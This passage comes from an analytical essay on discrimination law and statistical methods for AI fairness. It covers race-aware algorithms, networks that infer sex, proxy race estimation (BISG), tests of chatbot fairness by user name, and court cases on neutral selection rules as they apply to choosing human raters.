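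Some uses of a protected attribute are harmless because the user's request calls for them. A Muslim user who asks for recipes that fit her religion wants the chatbot to take it into account, and a pregnant user needs different advice about medicines. The risk is greater when a company guesses the attribute or carries it over from an unrelated conversation, such as when a user mentions her religion while planning a meal and later gets different advice about mortgages because of it.

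### Whether awareness of race is discrimination

Ho and Xiang warned that adjusting models by race carries serious legal risks. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, replies that they assumed the adjustments discriminate when they asked how affirmative action law could justify them. In her view, a developer should first ask whether anyone has suffered a worse decision because of race, and doesn't need a defence if nobody has.

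Kim bases her argument on ordinary employment cases. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man lost a promotion after his employer advertised the post nationally to attract a more diverse group of applicants. A federal appeals court found no discrimination, because having to compete with a larger number of qualified people isn't a harm the law recognises. The employer had considered diversity when it designed the process but not when it chose whom to appoint. Kim reads *Ricci* the same way, as a case about people who had already taken a test and relied on its results.

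This reasoning supports many repairs to training data. Suppose supervisors have consistently rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. A developer that removes those evaluations from its data is aware of race, but a White applicant has no right to benefit from biased ratings. Kim takes the same view of oversampling a group with too little data. But she thinks choosing the top scorers within each race to produce proportional results is probably unlawful.

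Rater weights fall between these examples. They resemble oversampling because they correct a dataset and don't decide anyone's application. But a rule that group B must have exactly half the influence looks like the fixed numerical balancing that Kim warns against. A laboratory would be in a better position if it could show that the weights correct an error, such as a model misjudging what Black users find offensive, than if it only wanted the panel to match the census.

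Kim goes further and defends some models that use race when they make predictions. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If unstable housing is a weaker predictor of reoffending for Black defendants than for White ones, a model that ignores race may overstate the risk for Black defendants with unstable housing. Including race would let the model weight housing differently for each group. She argues that this need not be disparate treatment, because race alone doesn't determine anyone's result and the model isn't designed to reach a fixed proportion. Many lawyers would disagree, since the model still treats two otherwise identical people differently because of race.

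Kim's argument about causation is more original. A rejected applicant usually has to show that she would have succeeded if her race had been different. When a model is used to make the decision, Kim says it is better to compare that model with the one the developer would have built without considering race. But the developer could have built many such models by choosing different datasets, features and methods, and even a different random sample of the same data can change some people's results. The applicant may therefore be able to show only that her chances changed.

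This argument is persuasive when a developer considers race from the beginning and never builds another version. It is much weaker when a company retrains a finished model with racial weights and releases the new one, because the old model is an obvious baseline. An applicant whom the old model accepted but the new one rejects can point to both results.

Kim wrote a year before *SFFA*. Her basic distinction between designing a process and deciding about a person still holds after that decision, because the universities had considered race in individual applications. But a court would reject much of her argument if it took the ban to cover any policy with a partly racial purpose, which is one of the readings Kohler-Hausmann describes.

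### Fair networks that infer sex

Many developers try to stay within the law by using race or sex only during training. The finished model never receives the attribute, so they argue that it can't treat people differently because of it. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested this argument on image classifiers in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* and found that it can fail.

The researchers trained networks on photographs of celebrities to predict traits such as whether a person was smiling or young. During training, they added a penalty for unequal results, such as labelling a larger share of women than men as smiling. They tested 72 pairings of a predicted trait with a protected trait, using 12 penalty strengths for each. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could recover the protected trait from the network's last internal layer.

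A stronger penalty generally made the trait easier to recover. The correlation was positive in 71 of the 72 pairings and statistically significant in 62. In networks that predicted whether people were attractive, the classifier told men from women with up to 98 percent accuracy. The networks had learned to recognise sex from the photographs, despite having no field for it, because doing so helped equalise the results.

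Recognising sex is different from using it, so the researchers built a second kind of network that used it openly. One output, f, scored the original task and another, g, guessed the person's sex. The final score was:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

The formula adds or subtracts points according to each person's guessed sex, which has the same effect as setting different cutoffs for men and women. It reproduced the penalised networks' decisions about as well as retraining those networks from a new random start did. The researchers then replaced each person's guessed sex with a typical value from the other group. This changed up to 30 percent of decisions in the fairest networks, while ordinary retraining changed about 7 percent.

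Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such networks can commit disparate treatment even though they never receive the protected attribute. The result also limits Kim's point about causation. Random variation makes it hard to say why one person got a particular decision, but statistics across the whole group can still show a pattern that random variation can't explain, such as the difference between 30 percent and 7 percent.

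The finding doesn't apply to every fair model. The methods studied force equal rates of positive decisions, and sex is easy to see in a photograph. When the penalty only slightly narrowed the gap between groups, few decisions depended on the guessed trait. An opinion weight has no penalty for unequal results, so it gives the model no incentive to infer the user's group. Conditioning on a user's group does create that incentive, and the model may be able to infer the group from names and dialects.

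Lohaus and colleagues note that European law gives organisations more freedom than US law to treat groups differently when they are correcting indirect discrimination.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, bans employers from raising minority candidates' test scores or ranking each race separately, as some did in the 1980s. *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Com'n* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, 1983) describes how a state agency raised minority candidates' scores on a promotion exam for prison captains, apparently to avoid another lawsuit.

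The section forbids anyone selecting or referring candidates for a job or promotion from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Suppose a hiring model has a pass mark of 70 and adds five points for members of group B. An applicant from group B who scores 66 before the adjustment passes, while an applicant from group A who scores 68 fails. If the model's score counts as a test result, the employer has broken the rule, whatever its reason for adding the points.

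Some hiring models may not be tests under section 703(l). Kim suggests that the word "test" may not cover software that draws on a person's history, such as the contents of a CV, instead of setting tasks. The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) also read the section narrowly, concluding in *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* that it didn't stop the state from adding candidates from under-represented groups to the list from which agencies could hire, since this left the scores unchanged. But falling outside section 703(l) wouldn't make the five points lawful, because the general ban on disparate treatment still applies.

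Opinion weights for a general chatbot are much further from the statute's text, because a rater who prefers answer 2 isn't taking a test and nobody uses her choice to decide whether to hire her. But Congress banned vendors from weighting scores by race on an entry test that decides who gets work, if the applicants are seeking jobs as employees.

The case is harder when the weighted opinions go into a hiring model. Suppose recruiters compare pairs of CVs and the developer gives Black recruiters' choices more weight. Every applicant faces the same formula and cutoff, so an applicant from group A who scores 68 can't say that anyone adjusted her score because of her race. The developer changed how the test works before anyone took it, which is closer to the design work that *Ricci* allows. She could still argue that the developer chose the weights to favour group B, and evidence of that purpose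 would support an ordinary treatment claim.

A hiring model trained with a penalty for unequal results is more open to legal challenge, because it may infer each applicant's race and adjust her score accordingly, even if no one wrote a rule to do so. An employer could check by swapping the inferred race, as Lohaus and colleagues did with sex, and counting how many decisions change. If 30 percent changed, the employer would know it had a problem, and a rejected applicant who obtained the results would have strong evidence against it.

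## Estimating group membership without asking

Some raters decline to state their race, chatbots don't usually ask users, and most lenders aren't allowed to ask. A company can still estimate race from names, addresses or writing. These estimates can give a rough picture of how a system treats large groups, but they are often wrong about individuals, and the errors can make a gap between groups look much larger or smaller than it is. Discrimination law still applies when a company estimates race, because rejecting someone over a guess about her race is still rejecting her because of race.

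### Surname and address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with Census Bureau figures on the racial mix of people with each common surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The last term is the share of a racial group's members who live in that place, which is different from the group's share of the place's residents. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the final step is to divide each value by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

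Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A, 45 percent to group B and 5 percent to group C. Members of A are four times as likely as members of B to live in a particular neighbourhood, and members of C are twice as likely. For someone with that surname who lives there, the calculation is:

| Group | From surname | Relative likelihood of place | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
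| A | 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

This calculation assumes that surname and place are independent within each racial group, so once you know someone's race, also knowing her surname doesn't help you predict where she lives. This is rarely exactly true. In *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who may be more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. Relatives with the same surname also tend to live near one another.

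In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. They ran it on the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, which include self-reported race, and labelled each voter with the most likely group. About 81 percent of the labels were right, but the method labelled only 65 percent of Black voters as Black and mislabelled 32 percent as White. According to *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, BISG often mistakes members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods for White people.

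These errors would badly distort the results from a small panel. Suppose the laboratory has 40 Black and 960 White raters and labels them with North Carolina's error rates. It would label about 90 people as Black, but only 26 of them would actually be Black. If 60 percent of Black raters and 40 percent of White raters find a joke offensive, the laboratory would measure a gap of about 5.5 points instead of 20. It could adjust the estimates for the small number of Black raters on the panel, but it would then miss more of those raters.

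### Likeliest group or probabilities

Researchers can give each person a single group label or keep the probabilities of membership in each group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), starting with an imaginary lender in two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich neighbourhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poor one has 30 and 70. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a true gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who labels people by address would put everyone in the rich neighbourhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B, and measure a gap of 100 points.

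An analyst who keeps the probabilities counts each person partly in each group:

estimated rate for group A = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to group A, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved her and 0 otherwise. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points only because the lender treats neighbours alike regardless of their group.

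Suppose the lender also favours group A within each neighbourhood. It approves 90 percent of A and 60 percent of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40 percent of A and 10 percent of B in the poor one.

| Lender | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours group A among neighbours | 50 points | 62 points | 25 points |

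The calculation gives every resident of a neighbourhood the same probability of belonging to A, so it divides A's advantage between both groups and understates the second lender's gap. This is a serious weakness because unequal treatment of neighbours is better evidence of discrimination than a difference between rich and poor areas.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They estimated race from location alone, because the public records leave out surnames, and then compared the results with the race applicants had reported. Labels overstated the gap in approvals between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while probabilities understated it. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50 to 90 percent increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5 to 63 percent.

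These errors matter because regulators have relied on such estimates. The CFPB's *proxy methodology* describes using BISG to supervise lenders and enforce the law on loans other than mortgages. The method, which Republican critics called junk science, supported the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank in 2013.

BISG can also understate gaps, although its critics mainly complained that it exaggerates them. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that its errors reduced the measured racial gap in small business loan approvals by 43 percent. At that rate, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.7.

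Xin and colleagues show that errors in estimated race can shrink and inflate a measured gap at the same time. They gave each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for a person of that age and sex in the same ZIP code. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for voters who reported being Black than for those who reported being White. Random mislabelling would have cut this gap to about $1.71, because White voters mislabelled as Black pull down that group's average. But the gap measured with estimated race was $3.42, because the errors were also correlated with local racial mix and income, which are related to premiums. These data probably exaggerate the effect of address, because everyone of the same age and sex in a ZIP code has the same premium.

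### Corrections and bounds

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, proposed a correction that compares people with different surnames in the same place. Suppose 80 percent of local people with one surname are Black and 20 percent are White, while for another surname it's the other way round. If 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second are registered Democrats, then:

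0.8b + 0.2w = 0.70

0.2b + 0.8w = 0.40

Here b and w are the registration rates for Black and White residents. The solution is b = 80 percent and w = 30 percent, a gap of 50 points. If the two surnames are equally common, keeping the probabilities would give a gap of only 18 points.

In North Carolina voter records, the true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The most popular BISG method estimated it at 24.1 points, and the corrected method at 48.5. The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, so it suits a study of party registration better than an audit of a chatbot that can see users' names and might respond to the names themselves.

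An analyst who doesn't trust such assumptions can report a range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that names and addresses generally can't determine the true gap, and derives the narrowest range consistent with the data. In the example of the lender that favours group A, the analyst sees 81 approvals in the rich neighbourhood and 19 in the poor one. The gap is 78 points if as many of these approvals as possible went to group A, and 2 points if as many as possible went to group B.

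Such ranges are often too wide to be useful. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million American tax returns and found that this kind of range couldn't show whether the tax authority audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. They narrowed the range with further assumptions, which they checked against self-reported race for some taxpayers. They concluded that the authority, which doesn't know taxpayers' race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. That range is still wide, but it leaves little doubt that Black taxpayers were audited more often.

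More recent methods also depend on how well the available information separates the groups. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested one on income data that included people's actual race. The method estimated a gap of 0.034 for the comparison best supported by the data, close to the true 0.028, but its estimates for two less well supported comparisons were far from the true values.

### Raters and chatbot users

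A vendor usually knows its raters' names and addresses because it has to pay them, so it could apply BISG to Americans who decline to answer. It couldn't do this for most of the people who rated InstructGPT's answers, because few countries have the necessary tables. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that uses lists of names associated with each group. Someone still has to compile those lists, which will be least helpful where groups share names.

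A chatbot often has even less information. It may know a user's first name but not her surname or address. When LinkedIn checked estimates against the race that some members had reported, estimates based on first names and surnames alone were slightly more accurate overall than BISG but less accurate for smaller racial groups.

Developers could also estimate race from how people write, but this may measure something other than race. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 Black users and 9,000 others, and that 30 percent of the Black users and 1 percent of the others write to it in Black vernacular English. A perfect dialect detector would find 390 people, of whom 300 are Black, and would miss the other 700 Black users. If the chatbot gives bad answers to 20 percent of messages in the dialect and 10 percent of other messages, the detector would show a gap of 10 points. The true gap between Black users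 and others would be only 2.9 points, because most Black users don't write to the chatbot in the dialect. The developer would do better to report the 10-point gap as a gap between dialects, which is useful to know and doesn't require guessing anyone's race.

Guessing a rater's race from their judgments would probably work even less well. Race only weakly predicts individual ratings, so a few ratings provide little evidence of a person's race.

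### OpenAI's test of users' names

OpenAI studied the effect of users' names on chatbot responses without guessing who the users were. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used 1.1 million opening messages that ChatGPT subscribers had written in English up to January 2024. OpenAI had models answer the same message under different names, some typical of women or men and some typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

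A second language model then judged whether the difference between two answers matched a harmful stereotype. Chance alone can produce such differences. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" project ideas, and the chatbot suggests early childhood education half the time and engineering the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the user with a woman's name will get education and the user with a man's name will get engineering. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of reversed pairs from the share of stereotyped pairs, which leaves zero in this case.

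They found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. Across random messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and above 2 percent when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. On four tasks, four models showed 3 to 12 times as much bias before reinforcement learning as after it. This is some evidence that careful feedback can reduce bias, although the comparison doesn't show whether the raters' demographics contributed.

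The racial results are less reliable because the judging model's assessments matched those of human raters closely for gender stereotypes but less closely for racial ones. The researchers balanced the raters by gender for one task and by racial identity for the other.

The test also changes only the name, not the message. If women and men ask for career advice in different ways, and the chatbot gives worse answers to one way of asking, the test won't detect it. The study covered only fairness to the person using the chatbot, whereas hiring tests with invented candidates examine fairness to the people a user asks about. OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

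### The law on inferred traits

Under American discrimination law, liability can depend on why a company made a decision, and that reason can be a guess about someone's group membership. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing company had turned down a Muslim applicant because her headscarf broke its dress code. She hadn't said why she wore it, but a manager guessed that it was for religious reasons. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable under Title VII without knowing an applicant's religion for certain, if it rejects the applicant to avoid making a religious accommodation.

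The same reasoning should apply to race. If the vendor holds 120 places for applicants whose estimated probability of being Black is above 50 percent, it is using a racial quota based on less accurate data. White applicants would have the same claims as before, and the vendor would also turn away Black applicants it mistook for White. No court seems to have decided such a case about raters.

Using estimates to measure gaps between large groups is much safer, as long as people who make decisions about individuals can't see the estimates. Chen and colleagues describe this division in lending, where regulators used estimated race to assess lenders but lenders couldn't use it to decide on loans. Some insurance regulators also accept estimates. Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance both anticipate that insurers may infer race when they have no direct record of it.

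A lender can estimate race from names and addresses already in its files without asking anyone a forbidden question. But the privilege for self-tests doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, so a regulator or rejected applicant might be able to use the results against the lender.

European law is stricter because it can apply to the estimate itself, even if no decision follows. Article 9 of the GDPR can cover traits that someone could deduce from other data, so a file listing each rater's probable ethnicity would very likely count as sensitive, even if some guesses are wrong. Consent is also a problem, since a rater who skipped the ethnicity question has hardly given explicit consent to a guess. The AI Act's permission for bias work might apply instead, if the company can show that it needs the estimates and that they are accurate enough to detect the bias. Totals for large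 groups carry much less risk because they reveal nothing about an identifiable person.

### Measuring gaps without a list of people's races

LinkedIn built a system that calculates such totals without giving any team a list of members' races. Only about 6 percent of its American members had reported their race, and they weren't a random sample. The system combines these answers with BISG estimates (Badrinarayanan et al.). One team holds the racial data, and another holds the results of the AI system being tested, such as whether it made an error about each member.

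1. The first team randomly changes about 5 percent of the reported answers, so nobody can be certain that a particular record is true. It also reduces very high probabilities, which makes it harder to tell reported answers from estimates.
2. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key, and then encrypts the other team's encrypted IDs. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the first team can match the two sets of records without seeing whose they are.
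3. The second team encrypts its test results in a way that still allows arithmetic. The first team multiplies them by the racial probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
4. The second team decrypts only the totals for each racial category, and the system deletes the records for individual members.

LinkedIn also requires a minimum number of records and forbids teams from repeating a measurement with only a few people changed. These rules prevent teams from working out one rater's score by comparing two monthly averages. Members can opt out. The system can process 20 million records from each team in under an hour.

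None of this makes the estimates more accurate. In a trial without the encrypted arithmetic, LinkedIn estimated that 23.3 percent of White members and 21.9 percent of Black members held senior roles. It used the formula that keeps the probabilities, so it may have understated the gap, as that formula did with mortgages. The random changes to members' answers add more error, which LinkedIn hadn't yet corrected.

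Airbnb measures how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races, using an outside partner's estimates of how each guest's race would be perceived. Perceived race is arguably the better measure here, because a host who discriminates is reacting to a name or photograph. Meta uses BISG with encryption and added noise, but its system helps change which advertisements people see as well as measuring the results, so it is harder to defend as measurement alone.

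A rating project could adapt LinkedIn's design by leaving the demographic data with the vendor and the judgments with the laboratory. This might also help it meet the AI Act's condition that no other party receives the sensitive data. But the totals would be unreliable for a group of 40 people. A panel of 1,000 is small enough for the vendor to ask everyone again, explain how it will protect the answers, and accept that some people will still refuse.

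## Selecting raters by neutral substitutes for race or sex

A laboratory may be able to recruit a varied panel without considering any applicant's race or sex. It can sample at random, advertise more widely, or choose people by where they live, what they know or what they think. These methods are legally safer than a quota but give the laboratory less control over who is on the panel. They can still be unlawful, because a rule that doesn't mention race can be intentional discrimination if the laboratory chose it for its racial effect.

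### Random samples and wider outreach

Coyne would choose raters at random when they are meant to represent the public. If the laboratory drew 1,000 US adults at random and all of them took part, about 120 would be Black, and the number would usually fall between 100 and 140. The panel would also roughly match the population on religion, politics and traits that the laboratory never thought to ask about.

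Most people ignore such invitations. Suppose the laboratory writes to 20,000 randomly chosen adults, of whom 2,400 are Black, and 3.5 percent of the Black adults and 5.2 percent of the others agree to take part. The panel will have 999 raters, of whom 84 are Black. That is more than twice as many Black raters as the vendor found, but still 36 short of a proportional share. The laboratory could narrow the gap by sending everyone reminders, lending phones to people who need them and letting raters work in the evening. If it also sets an entry test, the panel will represent only the people who can pass it.

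Sampling at random from a platform's existing members is cheaper, but the sample will tend to underrepresent the same groups the platform does. If 4 percent of the qualified members are Black, about 4 percent of the sample will be too.

Wider outreach can change who joins the platform, but its results are hard to predict, and the people it brings in may not be typical of their group. People who hear about the work through a college or a professional association are more likely to be graduates, and Lerner and colleagues found that raters' opinions were related to education but not to race.

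### Region, language and experience

The laboratory could instead recruit in places where many Black people live. Suppose 60 percent of the qualified applicants in those places are Black, compared with 4 percent elsewhere. To reach 120 Black raters, the laboratory would need to take about 143 of its 1,000 raters from those places. But 86 of the 120 would then live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and there would still be few Black raters from mixed areas. BISG estimates also tend to miss Black people who live in mixed areas.

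Substitutes for sex have the same kind of flaw. A laboratory that recruits through nursing associations will get mostly women, but nurses know far more about medicine than most women do. They would judge a medical chatbot well, but they would be a poor sample of women's opinions about jokes.

Language and experience work best as criteria when the task calls for them. A project that scores Spanish answers needs raters who read Spanish, and many of them will be Hispanic, so the laboratory gets some ethnic diversity without considering anyone's ethnicity. But it can't use a Spanish test to diversify a panel that scores English answers about tax.

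### Stated opinions

A laboratory that wants raters who disagree with one another can ask applicants for their opinions. Suppose 30 percent of adults in a national survey want chatbots to refuse to joke about religion, but only 15 percent of the laboratory's applicants do. The laboratory could reserve 300 of its 1,000 places for people who hold that view.

This balances the panel on one question but may do little for others. It also makes the panel useless for measuring opinion on that question, because the result will be 30 percent by design. Applicants may also lie once they work out which answer gets them the job.

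The main federal discrimination statutes don't cover political opinions, although some state laws protect employees' politics. Selecting raters by their religious opinions is riskier, because an employer that rejects people for thinking chatbots should encourage prayer may be rejecting them for their religion, which Title VII forbids. In Europe, replacing a question about race with one about politics wouldn't help, because the GDPR treats both kinds of data as special categories.

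### Grouping raters by their choices

People's general opinions of chatbots may not match how they judge particular answers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to group raters by their choices, without recording any of their traits.

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for, say two, and starts with one reward model for each.
2. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of her choices.
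3. It retrains each reward model using only the raters assigned to it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the groups settle.

Suppose a rater has made five comparisons. The first reward model gives each of her choices a probability of 0.7, and the second gives each 0.4. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.168 for the first model and 0.010 for the second, so the method assigns her to the first group. A single comparison would give only 0.7 against 0.4, so the method needs several judgments from each person.

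The developer then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group it serves worst, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ramesh and colleagues' method has a similar aim but requires the developer to know each rater's group in advance.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a single reward model trained on the conflicting preferences of two groups. Random guessing would be right half the time.

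| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage to the minority came as soon as it was outnumbered two to one. On a proportional panel, a group that makes up 12 percent of the population would be outnumbered about seven to one. If the group's preferences conflicted with everyone else's, a reward model trained on that panel's ratings could get them wrong more often than right.

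The researchers' theory leads to a similar conclusion. They prove that, for a group with distinctive preferences, a chatbot trained on a single reward model must fall short of the best one for that group by at least an amount proportional to:

ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the raters, and ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups. Raising the share from 4 to 12 percent reduces 1 − η from 0.96 to 0.88, so the minimum shortfall drops by only about 8 percent. The actual shortfall could drop by more, because the formula gives a lower limit.

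In the main experiments, the grouping method sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. The finished chatbot beat the original model 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standards and 60.0 percent by the other's. A chatbot trained on a single reward model with equal numbers of raters from each group won 56.0 and 52.0 percent of the time. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

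The study also used GPT-4 in place of human raters, with instructions about what to prefer. The researchers set the method to look for two groups because they had created two, but real raters may not form distinct groups. Identifying a worst-served group also requires a common scale, which reward scores lack. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores wouldn't change the predictions for that group, but it could make the group look much better served than the rest.

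Grouping raters by their choices is still a promising option legally, because the developer doesn't need to know anyone's race. But the method can find only disagreements among the existing raters. A laboratory could use it on a short paid trial and then invite more people whose choices resemble those of a small group. If its staff tried different groupings until they found one that matched race, they would be selecting by race indirectly.

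### Language models as raters

A laboratory could avoid recruiting raters by telling a language model to answer as, for example, a 60-year-old Black woman from Georgia. Nobody would lose paid work to a racial quota, so no rejected applicant could sue. But the model's answers may not resemble those of the people it imitates.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. When the researchers told a model to speak as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined the group would say than to what its members said, and they varied less than real people's answers. Newer models may do better, but there is reason to expect some of the problem to last. A short description gives a model little more than a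 list of traits, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that such traits did almost nothing to improve predictions of new people's ratings.

Lack of variety can distort even a simple count. Suppose 60 percent of Black adults find a joke offensive, and the model correctly predicts that a Black adult is more likely than not to do so. If the laboratory asks for 120 simulated Black raters and the model gives the most likely answer each time, all 120 will call the joke offensive. Adding another 1,000 won't help, because they all come from the same model and share its errors.

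Simulated raters also come closest to the stereotyping that the Supreme Court condemned in *SFFA*, because researchers who simulate them start by assuming that race predicts views. They are useful for testing software, which is how Chakraborty and colleagues used them, because the researchers know what each rater is supposed to prefer, but they are weak evidence of what any group thinks.

### Proving a hidden purpose

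If the laboratory recruits real people under a neutral rule, a rejected applicant may argue that the rule was a cover for selecting by race. The leading case on proof is *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), in which a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for a racially mixed housing development. The Supreme Court ruled against the challengers because they hadn't proved a racial purpose, and a racially unequal effect alone doesn't violate the Constitution.

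A government rarely admits to such a purpose, so courts look at the circumstances. Hardiman (2026) lists the main kinds of evidence in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, a decision of the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. These include the rule's effect on each race, the history behind it, the events leading up to it, any departure from normal procedure, and what officials said at the time. Even if race was one motive, the government can escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without that motive.

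Knowing that a selection rule will favor one race or sex is different from adopting it for that reason. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the state gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, so the rule shut many women out of the better jobs, and the legislature knew it. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the state had acted "in spite of" the harm to women, not "because of" it. A laboratory may therefore use a Spanish test because the work is in Spanish, even if it knows the test will admit more Hispanic applicants.

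Section 1981 and Title VII also forbid intentional discrimination, so a private company can't make a racial quota lawful by using postal codes in place of race. But the *Comcast* rule could complicate a freelancer's claim. Suppose the vendor reserves places for residents of six mostly Black postal codes and rejects a White applicant from elsewhere. The vendor would have rejected her because of her address even if she were Black, so she would have to argue that it wouldn't have adopted the postal-code rule but for race. No court seems to have decided how *Comcast* applies to such a claim by a rater.

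### Philadelphia's postal codes

The facts of *Sargent* resemble the laboratory's plan. In 2021 Philadelphia changed how it admitted students to four selective high schools. Qualified applicants from six zip codes got in automatically, while other qualified applicants entered a lottery for the remaining seats. In five of the six zip codes, about 65 to 95 percent of residents were Black or Hispanic.

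The official whose office picked the areas said that the office had considered only how few students each area had been sending to the four schools, and never race. Other evidence suggested that race had played a part. The school board had set a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of qualified students from 33.8 to at least 52 percent, to bring it closer to their share of the population. The district's chief of equity testified that race was always "part of the conversation". The district also announced the new rules the day before applications opened.

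Hardiman and his colleagues held that a judge or jury could reasonably find a racial purpose and sent the case back for that decision, but did not themselves find that the district had discriminated. The law firm Ogletree Deakins identifies three factors in the court's analysis: who lived in the favoured areas, how decisive the preference was, and how closely it was tied to the goal of racial proportions. All three would count against a laboratory that reserved 143 places for residents of mostly Black areas in order to reach 120 Black raters.

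### The Montgomery County case

Courts also disagree about what effect a challenger has to prove. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, upheld a neutral admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school. After the school began reserving seats for students from each middle school, Asian American students received fewer offers than the year before. The majority found no discriminatory intent, and no unlawful effect because Asian American students' share of offers was still higher than their share of applicants.

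The Fourth Circuit worried that comparing results before and after a change would turn the old racial mix into a permanent quota, so that a school could never change its admissions policy without being sued. Hardiman replies that challengers must also prove a racial purpose, so a change made without one would survive a challenge whatever its effect on the racial mix. That seems right in principle, though the school would still have to pay to defend itself in court.

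The outcome of a case about raters could depend on this difference. Suppose a public university chooses 1,000 raters, and 30 percent of its applicants are Asian American. Under an old skills test, Asian Americans won 450 of the places. The university adopts a new rule, partly to reduce that number, and they now win 330.

| Appeals court | Effect that a challenger must prove | Result for the university |
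|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | The group's share of places is below its share of applicants | The challenge fails, since 33 percent is more than 30 |
| Third Circuit (*Sargent*) | A real drop for the group, or harm to an individual | The challenge can continue |
| Second Circuit (New York) | Harm to an individual because of race | An applicant whom the rule excluded can continue |

The New York case shows how much the courts disagree. The city changed admissions to its specialised high schools, allegedly to reduce the number of Asian American students, but in some years the number rose. The Second Circuit still let the case proceed because individual students could have lost their chance of a place.

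The Supreme Court agreed on October 19, 2026 to settle the disagreement. The Association for Education Fairness presents the suing parents' side in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Montgomery County, a suburb of Washington, runs selective programmes at four middle schools. After a consultant's report criticised racial gaps in enrolment, the county began judging applicants partly against pupils at similar schools. The Asian American share of invitations to one science programme fell from 45.6 to 31.5 percent.

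During the pandemic the county switched to a lottery for pupils whose standard test scores were in the top 15 percent among pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. According to the Association for Education Fairness, a pupil at one of the richest schools had to reach the district's 93rd percentile in mathematics to enter the science lottery, while a pupil at one of the poorest needed only the 60th. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the county's lawyers call the system a "colorblind lottery". The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still got at least their share of places.

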